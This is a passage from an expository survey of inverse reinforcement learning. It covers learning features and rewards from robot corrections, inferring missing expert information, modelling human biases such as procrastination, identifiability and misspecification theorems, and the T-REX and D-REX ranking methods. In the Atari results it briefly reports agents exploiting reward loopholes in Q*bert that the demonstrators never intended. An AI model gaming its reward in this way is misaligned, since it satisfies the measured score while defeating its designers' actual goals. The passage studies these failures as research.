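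*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to how much the robot must learn from each demonstration. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may be avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup upright or taking a curved route. Deep IRL has to use the same few demonstrations to learn both which features matter and how to weight them. With traces, the robot learns a feature separately, and the traces include states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as holding coffee directly above a laptop.

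The 2021 study also tested whether other people could teach features. Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants used a simulated arm. After practice, they gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not significantly less accurate than the expert's (p = 0.096), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

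Even when the participants taught the features, FERL learned more accurate rewards than deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). However, experts provided the corrections that set the weights. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home would have to identify the feature first, and a feature such as comfort may be hard to express by moving an arm.

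The 2022 extension lets a person teach every feature from scratch before giving demonstrations. It usually did better than deep IRL, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### A learned reward without separate features

Mehta and Losey do without the separate lesson. They make slightly altered copies of each path that a person demonstrates or corrects, and train neural networks to give the person's path a higher total reward than the copies. If R(ξ) is the total reward of the person's path and R(ξ′) that of a copy, the networks maximise the probability

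exp(R(ξ)) / (exp(R(ξ)) + exp(R(ξ′)))

The final reward is the average output of three networks. Each network calculates its output directly from the state, so the method doesn't have to detect a missing feature before learning about it. If some features are available, the networks can use those too.

Mehta and Losey compared this method with FERL and with Coactive, which changes only the weights of existing features. Ten simulated people taught a real six-joint arm to stay close to a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright on the way to a goal. Each task had one feature for the goal and another for how to get there. Every method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten feature traces for each missing feature.

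The table compares how much true reward the arm's path lost under the learned mapping and under the other methods, after all 20 inputs.

| Features available | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Similar to both | Worse than FERL, similar to Coactive | Worse than both |
| Goal only | Better than FERL, similar to Coactive | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

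FERL did worse when features were missing, even though it received extra lessons about them. This seriously challenges the claim that people should teach features separately. But when the designer had already supplied the right features, the learned mapping's extra flexibility didn't help and sometimes hurt.

The people in this comparison were simulated and knew the correct reward. Mehta and Losey also tested their method with 15 real people, and it generally did better than other methods that learn without features, but that study did not include FERL. They also judged each method by the path the arm learned for its task, while the FERL experiments tested rewards at positions and on routes chosen at random. A network can learn one good path without learning a reward that works elsewhere, so the comparison does not show which method would do better in a new setting.

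### Information that only the expert had

Correcting a robot requires a person to be present, but many applications of IRL use old records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors prescribe treatment A when a patient's blood pressure is low, which happens 25% of the time, and treatment B when it is high. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

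Benac and colleagues instead assume that the experts acted almost optimally and calculate how much missing information would be needed to explain their choices. Their method first fits an ordinary reward, r(x, a), to the recorded state x and action a. It then keeps that reward fixed and adds an adjustment for each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital:

r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, cₖ) zₖ,ₐ

Each cₖ is a point in the space of recorded states. κ is close to 1 near that point and falls towards 0 further away, so zₖ,ₐ raises or lowers the reward for action a mainly near cₖ. The method looks for the smallest adjustments that explain the expert's actions and uses their average total size to measure missing information. It counts each adjustment once per episode because a single hidden fact may affect many decisions.

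The table shows the percentage of expert actions that the model reproduces, before and after the adjustments. In the navigation tasks, the percentages cover only the places where hidden information affects the choice.

| Task | Information available or hidden | Before | After | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One choice, one hidden fact | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Two choices, one hidden fact | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
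| Navigation | Two choices, two hidden facts | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All features but one | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
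| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The method fits the adjustments to the same decisions they explain, so the higher percentages after adjustment are not predictions. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative, because they depend on the number of hidden facts rather than the number of choices those facts affect, and they barely change when the learner gains only weak predictors. The intensive-care data came from real treatment decisions about low blood pressure, and even the full record required large adjustments. Doctors may have relied on bedside observations that nobody entered in the database.

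The experts may also have made mistakes or disagreed with one another. The method assumes near-optimal experts, so it treats all unexplained variation as a possible sign of missing information. It would attribute the delivery operator's idle mornings to an unrecorded reason, although there was none. Benac and colleagues therefore recommend the method when there is more reason to trust the experts than the records. It can show where information may be missing but cannot recover that information. Benac and colleagues also expect it to have difficulty when the record contains many variables.

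### Questions about neglected features

A learner may have the right feature but too little evidence about its weight. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may focus on avoiding a laptop and pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people. *Asking Smarter Questions* calls such a feature underspecified. An earlier method from the same group detects underspecified features from the variance in the demonstrations, but then relies on more demonstrations from someone who has already found the feature hard to demonstrate.

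The new method asks the person to choose between two paths instead. It keeps the estimated weights of features that the person taught well, discards the estimates for underspecified ones, and assumes irrelevant features, which a language model helps identify, have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should provide the most information. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, the paths tend to differ in those. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on.

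In two simulated scenes, the revised estimates raised the reward score by 13.0% over a standard preference method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with two underspecified features. In a study with 12 people, the revised estimates and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The system in this study received the correct list of underspecified features, so the study did not test the effect of detection mistakes.

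Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding an arm. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 in an earlier study where people gave new demonstrations. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer having them, and some wanted to balance all the features themselves. The simulations suggest a reason to let participants do so. When only one feature was underspecified, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. People who compare paths on one feature alone give no information about how much that feature should matter relative to the others.

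## A procrastinating student: mistaking an expert's errors for preferences

Even a learner with all the right features has to decide which of the expert's choices were mistakes. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models treat mistakes as random slips, but many human errors follow a pattern. People put off unpleasant tasks, overestimate their control over events and forget the same things repeatedly.

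In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. An observer knows the penalty and the utilities of working and relaxing, and tries to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

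### Why the standard model gets Alice wrong

A flawless planner would never behave like this. If R is greater than the cost of working, it would work on the first day, because waiting only adds to the penalty. If R is smaller, it would never do the task.

Steinhardt and Evans applied Bayesian IRL to Alice's choices, using a model that allowed for random errors of unknown size. After Alice had relaxed for six days, the model assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the task wasn't worth the effort to her. It did so because it assumed that her errors were random. If R is greater than 1, working is the better choice every day, so if Alice makes only random errors, she relaxes on any given day with a probability of at most 1/2, and on all six days with a probability of at most 1/64. If R is well below 1 and she makes few errors, the probability that she relaxes on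 all six days is close to 1.

On the ninth day Alice works, which a low R and few errors cannot explain. The model now fits the whole sequence best with a high level of random error. Nearly random choices reveal little about preferences, so after nine days the estimate of R is roughly back where it started. Anyone who cancelled the task on day six because Alice didn't seem to care would have made a confident mistake.

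Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model in which Alice might discount hyperbolically. With the usual exponential discounting, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number, so the first day of delay reduces that value much more than later days do.

Suppose that k = 1, R = 3.6 and the reward arrives two days after Alice works. Ignoring the tiny penalty, her options look like this:

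- Working today: −1 + 3.6/3 = 0.2
- Working tomorrow: −1/2 + 3.6/4 = 0.4

Working tomorrow looks better to Alice than working today, so she relaxes, and the next day she makes the same comparison again. On the ninth day she can't postpone the work any longer. Working is now worth 0.2 to her and giving up is worth 0, so she works. Any R between 3 and 6 produces this behaviour, so she values finishing the task at least three times as much as she dislikes doing it.

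When the model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. It estimated from her choices how strongly she discounted, but Steinhardt and Evans had to include this kind of error as a possibility.

### What a person knew and could do

A learner can also be wrong about what a person knows. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a learner might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords enjoys resetting them.

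Checking how well a reward predicts behaviour may not expose such mistakes. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time, and could easily score higher than one that infers the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong.

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that the expert had options they didn't have. Suppose roadworks close the delivery robot's path round the garden, and a flawless operator uses Street every morning. A learner whose model omits the roadworks infers that Street is at least as good as Path, and so that an urgent parcel is worth at most 1.25 ordinary ones, when it is actually worth 2. When the path reopens, the learner goes on using Street and earns 0.2 a day instead of 0.32. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied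 this kind of error in 2020, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they showed its effects can sometimes be catastrophic.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

A learner might try to avoid these assumptions by inferring the expert's errors and reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and skills. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if together they produce the policy the learner observes.

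Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner will turn the reward into that behaviour. For example, the flawless operator chooses Path every morning when all four plans are available. The following pairs of planner and reward all explain this perfectly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choose Path whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for choosing Path, 0 for anything else |
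| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for choosing Path, 0 for anything else |
| Choose the best plan | The true reward |
| Choose the worst plan | The true reward with every sign reversed |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The last pair describes an operator who hates deliveries, loves ruined flower beds and always does the opposite of what they want. A robot that adopted this operator's reward and planned well would stay in the depot or drive across the garden.

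Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any compatible pair therefore needs only a few extra lines to become a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
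2. Each degenerate pair takes only a few lines to build from the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest of all compatible pairs.
3. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. The true pair and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an accurate account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They support the conjecture with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

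One objection is that simplicity, measured by program length, depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Designing a language to favour the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

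A second objection is that people judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

Such assumptions can be modest. If the robot's designer states that both kinds of delivery have some value and that damage is bad, this rules out all four false rewards in the table. The second, for instance, gives ordinary parcels no value. Knowing whether each feature is good or bad is also what lets a learner improve on a reckless driver. But this knowledge leaves many possible weights, so the learner still needs a behavioural model.

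Another option is to learn the planner from many similar tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The learner has to assume some model of the expert's behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analyse how wrong that assumption can be for three common models, supposing that the learner has unlimited data. They judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

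| Learner's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Tolerates no error | Fails even without error |
| Boltzmann | The expert's most likely actions in each state must be exactly the optimal ones | Only β may be wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness may be wrong |

Maximum causal entropy is a version of maximum-entropy IRL for environments with uncertain outcomes. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices, and the weight sets the size of this bonus. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate also require the expert to take every action at least occasionally, though they expect most algorithms to work without this requirement.

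The robot's first operator meets the main condition for the Boltzmann model, because the operator chooses Path most often, on 50% of mornings, and Path is the best plan. The Boltzmann fit with the damage feature therefore ranks Path first, even though the operator's idle mornings don't follow the Boltzmann formula. If the operator had chosen Street on 50% of mornings and Path on 40%, the fit would have ranked Street first.

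The operator fails the stronger standard. Under the true reward, choosing Street every morning earns 0.20 a day, while choosing Path on three mornings in four and staying in on the fourth earns 0.24. The fitted reward reverses their order, giving them about 1.39 and 1.21. This would matter if Path were available on only some days and the robot had to choose between these two schedules.

Alice fails both standards. She is more likely to relax than work on eight of the nine days, although working is the better choice.

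### A slightly wrong discount rate

The learner also has to know how the expert discounts the future and what the expert's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate's 2023 results require both to be exactly right. In their 2024 sensitivity analysis, they prove that a small error can make the ranking of policies more than slightly wrong, contrary to what they had supposed.

They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 if they have little to do with each other. In every environment where actions affect what happens, even a slight error in the learner's discount rate removes any guarantee that the inferred reward will differ from the true one by less than 0.5. This applies to the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

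The cause is potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to its goal or stop at a halfway point first. Increase the reward for reaching the halfway point by 900 and reduce the reward for the next step by 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel out, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With a factor of 0.89, they leave a bonus of 10 for stopping halfway. If the other rewards are around 1, this bonus is large enough to determine the route. A learner that assumes 0.9 cannot distinguish the original reward from the altered one, but someone who discounts at 0.89 would behave quite differently under each.

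The same thing happens if the learner is wrong about the environment. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where an attempt to move right leads right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives -1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the two functions produce identical behaviour on this grid. On a grid where every move goes as intended, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

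Even with a correct model, small errors in the record of behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. A very weak preference for tea and a very weak preference for coffee both produce almost random choices, so a slight error in the observed frequencies can make one look like the other. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding large shaping terms, which don't affect behaviour, can make a reward large even when the preference that does affect behaviour is tiny.

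These are worst-case results, and it would be unusual for anyone's preferences to include a bonus of 900 offset by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may rule out such cases, provided the true reward is still allowed. Their theorems show that making the behavioural model slightly more accurate does not provide a guarantee, so a guarantee has to come from limiting the rewards in this way.

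### A correct model can still leave the advice uncertain

Alice's observer did much better with hyperbolic discounting, which extensive behavioural research suggests describes people well. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that knowing exactly how someone discounts may not reveal what would be best for them.

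In their example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, the benefits are worth 30, and going home is worth 0. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, so the plan looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

Whether the person joins depends on how they deal with this change of mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types:

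- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise.
- A naïve person doesn't foresee the change, so they join and then go home.
- A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins.

The Alice who relaxes because she expects to work tomorrow is naïve. A resolute Alice would have worked on day two.

Now compare the gym's original rewards with an altered set.

| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
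|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Join | −1 | 14 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

All three types behave the same under both sets of rewards. Before joining, joining and exercising is worth 1, and joining and going home is worth −1. After joining, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. But someone who didn't discount would earn 13 by joining and exercising under the original rewards, and −2 under the altered ones. An adviser concerned with the person's long-term interest would recommend the gym in the first case and advise against it in the second, but couldn't tell which advice is right from the person's behavior, however long they observed it.

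Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, unless the person and the adviser discount the first step by the same proportion. Alice's observer avoided the ambiguity because it already knew how unpleasant Alice found working, so it had only one number left to infer. An observer at the gym could rule out the altered rewards by assuming that nobody enjoys paying for membership.

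### When small modelling errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also prove a negative result. They measure a behavioural model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's behaviour. The divergence is zero if the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as they differ.

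The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues construct an expert whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

In their example, an action is any number between 0 and 1, and the best action is the number equal to an unknown parameter θ. The true θ is close to 0, but the expert greatly overrates a tiny interval of actions around 1. The interval is so narrow that the expert's behaviour as a whole is almost exactly what the model predicts. But the learner sees only a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the learner happens to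 see.

Their positive result assumes that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter increases further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

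where θ̂ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the average divergence between the expert and the model in the states the expert visits. The constant c is larger when the action probabilities depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the expected squared error in the reward.

Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The limit can also be too high to be useful. For an expert with discount factor γ* and a learner that assumes γ̃, they show that

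D ≤ 2|A|Rmax |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, D could be as high as 500. If the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, the squared error cannot exceed 9 anyway, so the guarantee says almost nothing unless c is very large.

The experiments therefore give the better reason for optimism. In the first set, simulated experts crossed a grid with lava to reach a goal of unknown value, or stopped at a nearer point worth 1. Their moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some experts underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. On three versions of the grid, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence between model and expert, and small divergences produced small errors.

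Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engines' power or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated its behaviour as truly human. The learner's model started as a near-optimal pilot, and as it became more like the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

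This is encouraging, but the learner's model improved by moving directly towards the right answer. A researcher who guesses at people's biases may improve the model in some ways and worsen it in others.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that rewards with nearly the same parameters can represent opposite preferences. These objections help explain why Hong and colleagues find that small errors in the discount rate do little harm, while Skalse and Abate prove that such errors can ruin the inference. Hong and colleagues' learner inferred only a single number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so it could not include shaping terms, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward.

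### Learning more from a biased expert

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) separates the harm a bias does from the harm done by misunderstanding it. The paper simulates experts with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. For each expert, it compares a learner that knows the exact bias with one that assumes Boltzmann errors.

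In 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards, the assumption that the expert makes Boltzmann errors harmed the inference far more than the expert's actual biases did. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted expert heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors infers that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the distant one.

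When the learner knew the bias, every kind of error except loss aversion could, at the right strength, make the expert more informative than a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues also found this in a driving simulator where a car had to merge into traffic. The drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four possible combinations of preferences.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity to true reward |
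|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Log loss is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives 1.386, so the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about their preferences. They merged in much the same way whatever they preferred. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, so their mistakes revealed their preferences. The similarity scores come from a second inference method, and a score of 1 means the recovered weights have exactly the right proportions.

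The learner didn't need a perfect model of the expert's bias. In many cases, knowing the kind of error but not its strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann errors. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was an improvement: the learner could treat an expert who discounted later rewards too heavily as one who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or the reverse.

These experts were simulated, and each had a single bias, whereas real people have several. Chan and colleagues caution that taking advantage of irrationality still requires a precise model of it.

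### When to model the expert's errors

Adding a plausible error to the model can make the inferred reward worse. With the damage feature included, the Boltzmann fit to the robot operator's choices makes an urgent parcel worth 1.45 ordinary ones, when its true worth is 2. Suppose the learner also allows for the operator sometimes oversleeping and leaving the robot in the depot. Any oversleeping rate from 0% to just under 10% of mornings fits the log equally well, if the learner adjusts the weights to match. As that rate rises, the estimated worth of an urgent parcel falls from 1.45 towards 1.25.

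The new model better describes the idle mornings, which had no good reason behind them. But once oversleeping explains those mornings, the learner's main remaining evidence is that the operator chooses Path only slightly more often than Street, so it infers that the two are almost equally good. It doesn't allow for the possibility that choosing Street is also a mistake.

The robot would still choose Path under all of these fits, so it would earn 0.32 a day, compared with the operator's 0.24. A robot can therefore outperform the expert in a familiar environment even when its error model gives the wrong relative values. But those values could lead it to the wrong choice if conditions changed. If delays on the path meant that only 65% of urgent parcels arrived in time, Path would still be better than Street under the true weights, at 0.26 to 0.2, but the robot would choose Street under every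 one of the fitted rewards.

Modelling the errors is most promising when the reward has only a few unknown parts and there is separate evidence about the expert's mistakes. For Alice, this could be a record of how she handles other deadlines, or her own account of what the paper means to her. For the robot, it could be the operator's admission that they often choose Street out of habit. Without such evidence, a learner may do better to assume only a limit on how much reward the expert loses through mistakes, and nothing about the kind of mistakes.

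## Demonstrations of uneven quality: rankings and bounds on error

Demonstrations of a task often vary in quality because they come from several people, or from one person who improved with practice. Someone may be able to rank the demonstrations, or bound how bad each one is, without knowing why the worse ones went wrong. Both rankings and bounds can lead to a reward whose best policy beats every demonstration. Syed and Schapire's game method requires a designer to know which features are good and which are bad, but rankings and bounds don't.

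### Learning a reward from a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. None of the demonstrations has to be good, because the reward only has to put them in the right order.

A neural network gives each state a reward, and R(τ) is the total over a demonstration τ. For each pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the training loss is

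−log [exp(R(τⱼ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ)))]

The fraction is the model's probability for the correct order. If the better demonstration has a total reward of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in ordinary IRL, but it cannot rank one demonstration above another. The network needs only the states in each demonstration, not the actions. Once it has learned a reward, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that reward.

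Suppose a supervisor compares two of the delivery operator's five-day weeks. In the better week, the operator chose Path three times and Street twice. In the worse week, the operator chose Path twice and Street three times. The better week averages 2.4 urgent parcels and 2 ordinary ones a day, and the worse week averages 1.6 and 3. A reward that agrees with the supervisor must satisfy 2.4w₁ + 2w₂ > 1.6w₁ + 3w₂, or 0.8w₁ > w₂, which means that Path is better than Street. The robot can then choose Path every morning, which the operator did in neither week. But neither week includes any damage, so the ranking doesn't constrain the damage weight, and Lawn might still score highest.

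### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking takes effort, and old records may come without any ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed D-REX, which makes its own:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε.
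3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.

The method assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and so many possible actions that a random one is almost never the best, and the copy picks the best action 60% of the time. The copy makes about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 when half its actions are random and 1,000 when all of them are. Noise also produces failures that the demonstrator never shows. A delivery robot that picks plans at random sometimes takes Lawn, so the learned reward penalises damage.

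The robot example also shows a limit of D-REX. Suppose it compares the operator's mornings with mornings on which the robot picks one of the four plans at random. The loss is smallest when a plan's reward rises with the logarithm of how often the operator chooses it. This gives the same parcel weights as the Boltzmann fit, so the robot chooses Path only because the operator already chose it most often. In longer tasks, noise can add more information because it shows where bad actions lead.

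When a demonstrator's mistakes follow a pattern, more noise doesn't always make behaviour worse. Alice, the procrastinating student, relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth, so she always finishes in time. If there is a 20% chance each day that a coin toss replaces her decision, she misses the deadline about 4% of the time. If a coin decides every day, she misses it only 0.2% of the time, because she has almost certainly done the work earlier. D-REX would rank the records from these two cases in the wrong order.

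In tests on seven Atari video games and two simulated robots, Brown and colleagues found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise. However, their demonstrators were partially trained programs, whose mistakes may differ from people's.

### Results on video games and simulated robots

The table compares each method's score with that of the best demonstration it received. T-REX had 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by their true scores, and D-REX had 10 unranked ones. Both sets came from partly trained programs.

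| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

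T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games and D-REX in six of seven. GAIL, the adversarial method from 2016, did worse than both in almost every game. These were impressive results in 2019, but each score is the average from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score, which a user would not have.

Some of the high scores also had little to do with the demonstrators' intentions. In Q*bert, T-REX's agent found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Another agent, given a reward of 1 for every step it survived, scored 17,074 in Q*bert and also beat the best D-REX demonstrations in Beam Rider and Breakout. Staying alive could therefore explain part of the gain in those games, but not the results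 in Enduro and Seaquest, where the survival agent scored 0 and 1.

D-REX also needed some human help. In early versions, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards, so Brown and colleagues added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

T-REX scored 0 in Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze and balancing several goals. When it learned from novice human players, it also failed in similar games, scoring 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human demonstration scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best scored 1,360. But it did far better than the novices in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

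The simulated robots had to move forward as far as possible. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, an agent trained with T-REX travelled 46.9 units after learning from demonstrations that reached at most 12.5, and 143.4 after learning from demonstrations that reached 89.9. An agent trained on the true reward travelled 199.1. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the T-REX agent travelled only 7.3, although the best demonstration reached 54.6. D-REX beat its best demonstration by 418% on HalfCheetah and by 77% on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but GAIL outperformed D-REX on Hopper.

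In most of these tests, T-REX had a perfect ranking of the demonstrations. On Hopper, it still worked well when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, its score fell from 587 to 0.03. Accuracy does not fully explain the results, because T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with 63% of the pairs right and failed in Pong with 80%.

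### When a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator

The D-REX paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. Write the true reward as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where w·φ(s) is the learned reward and ε(s) is its error in state s. The weights, ignoring their signs, must add up to at most 1. The learner's policy is then certain to beat the average demonstration if

J* − J_D > ‖Φ* − Φ̂‖∞ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

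The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the difference between the best possible value J* and the demonstrations' average value J_D. The first term on the right is the largest difference, across all features, between the optimal policy's feature expectations Φ* and the learner's Φ̂. The second term covers errors in the learned reward. The largest error in any state, ‖ε‖∞, can recur at every step, so it is divided by 1 − γ to give the discounted total. The factor of 2 appears because errors can make the optimal policy look worse than it is and the learner's policy look better.

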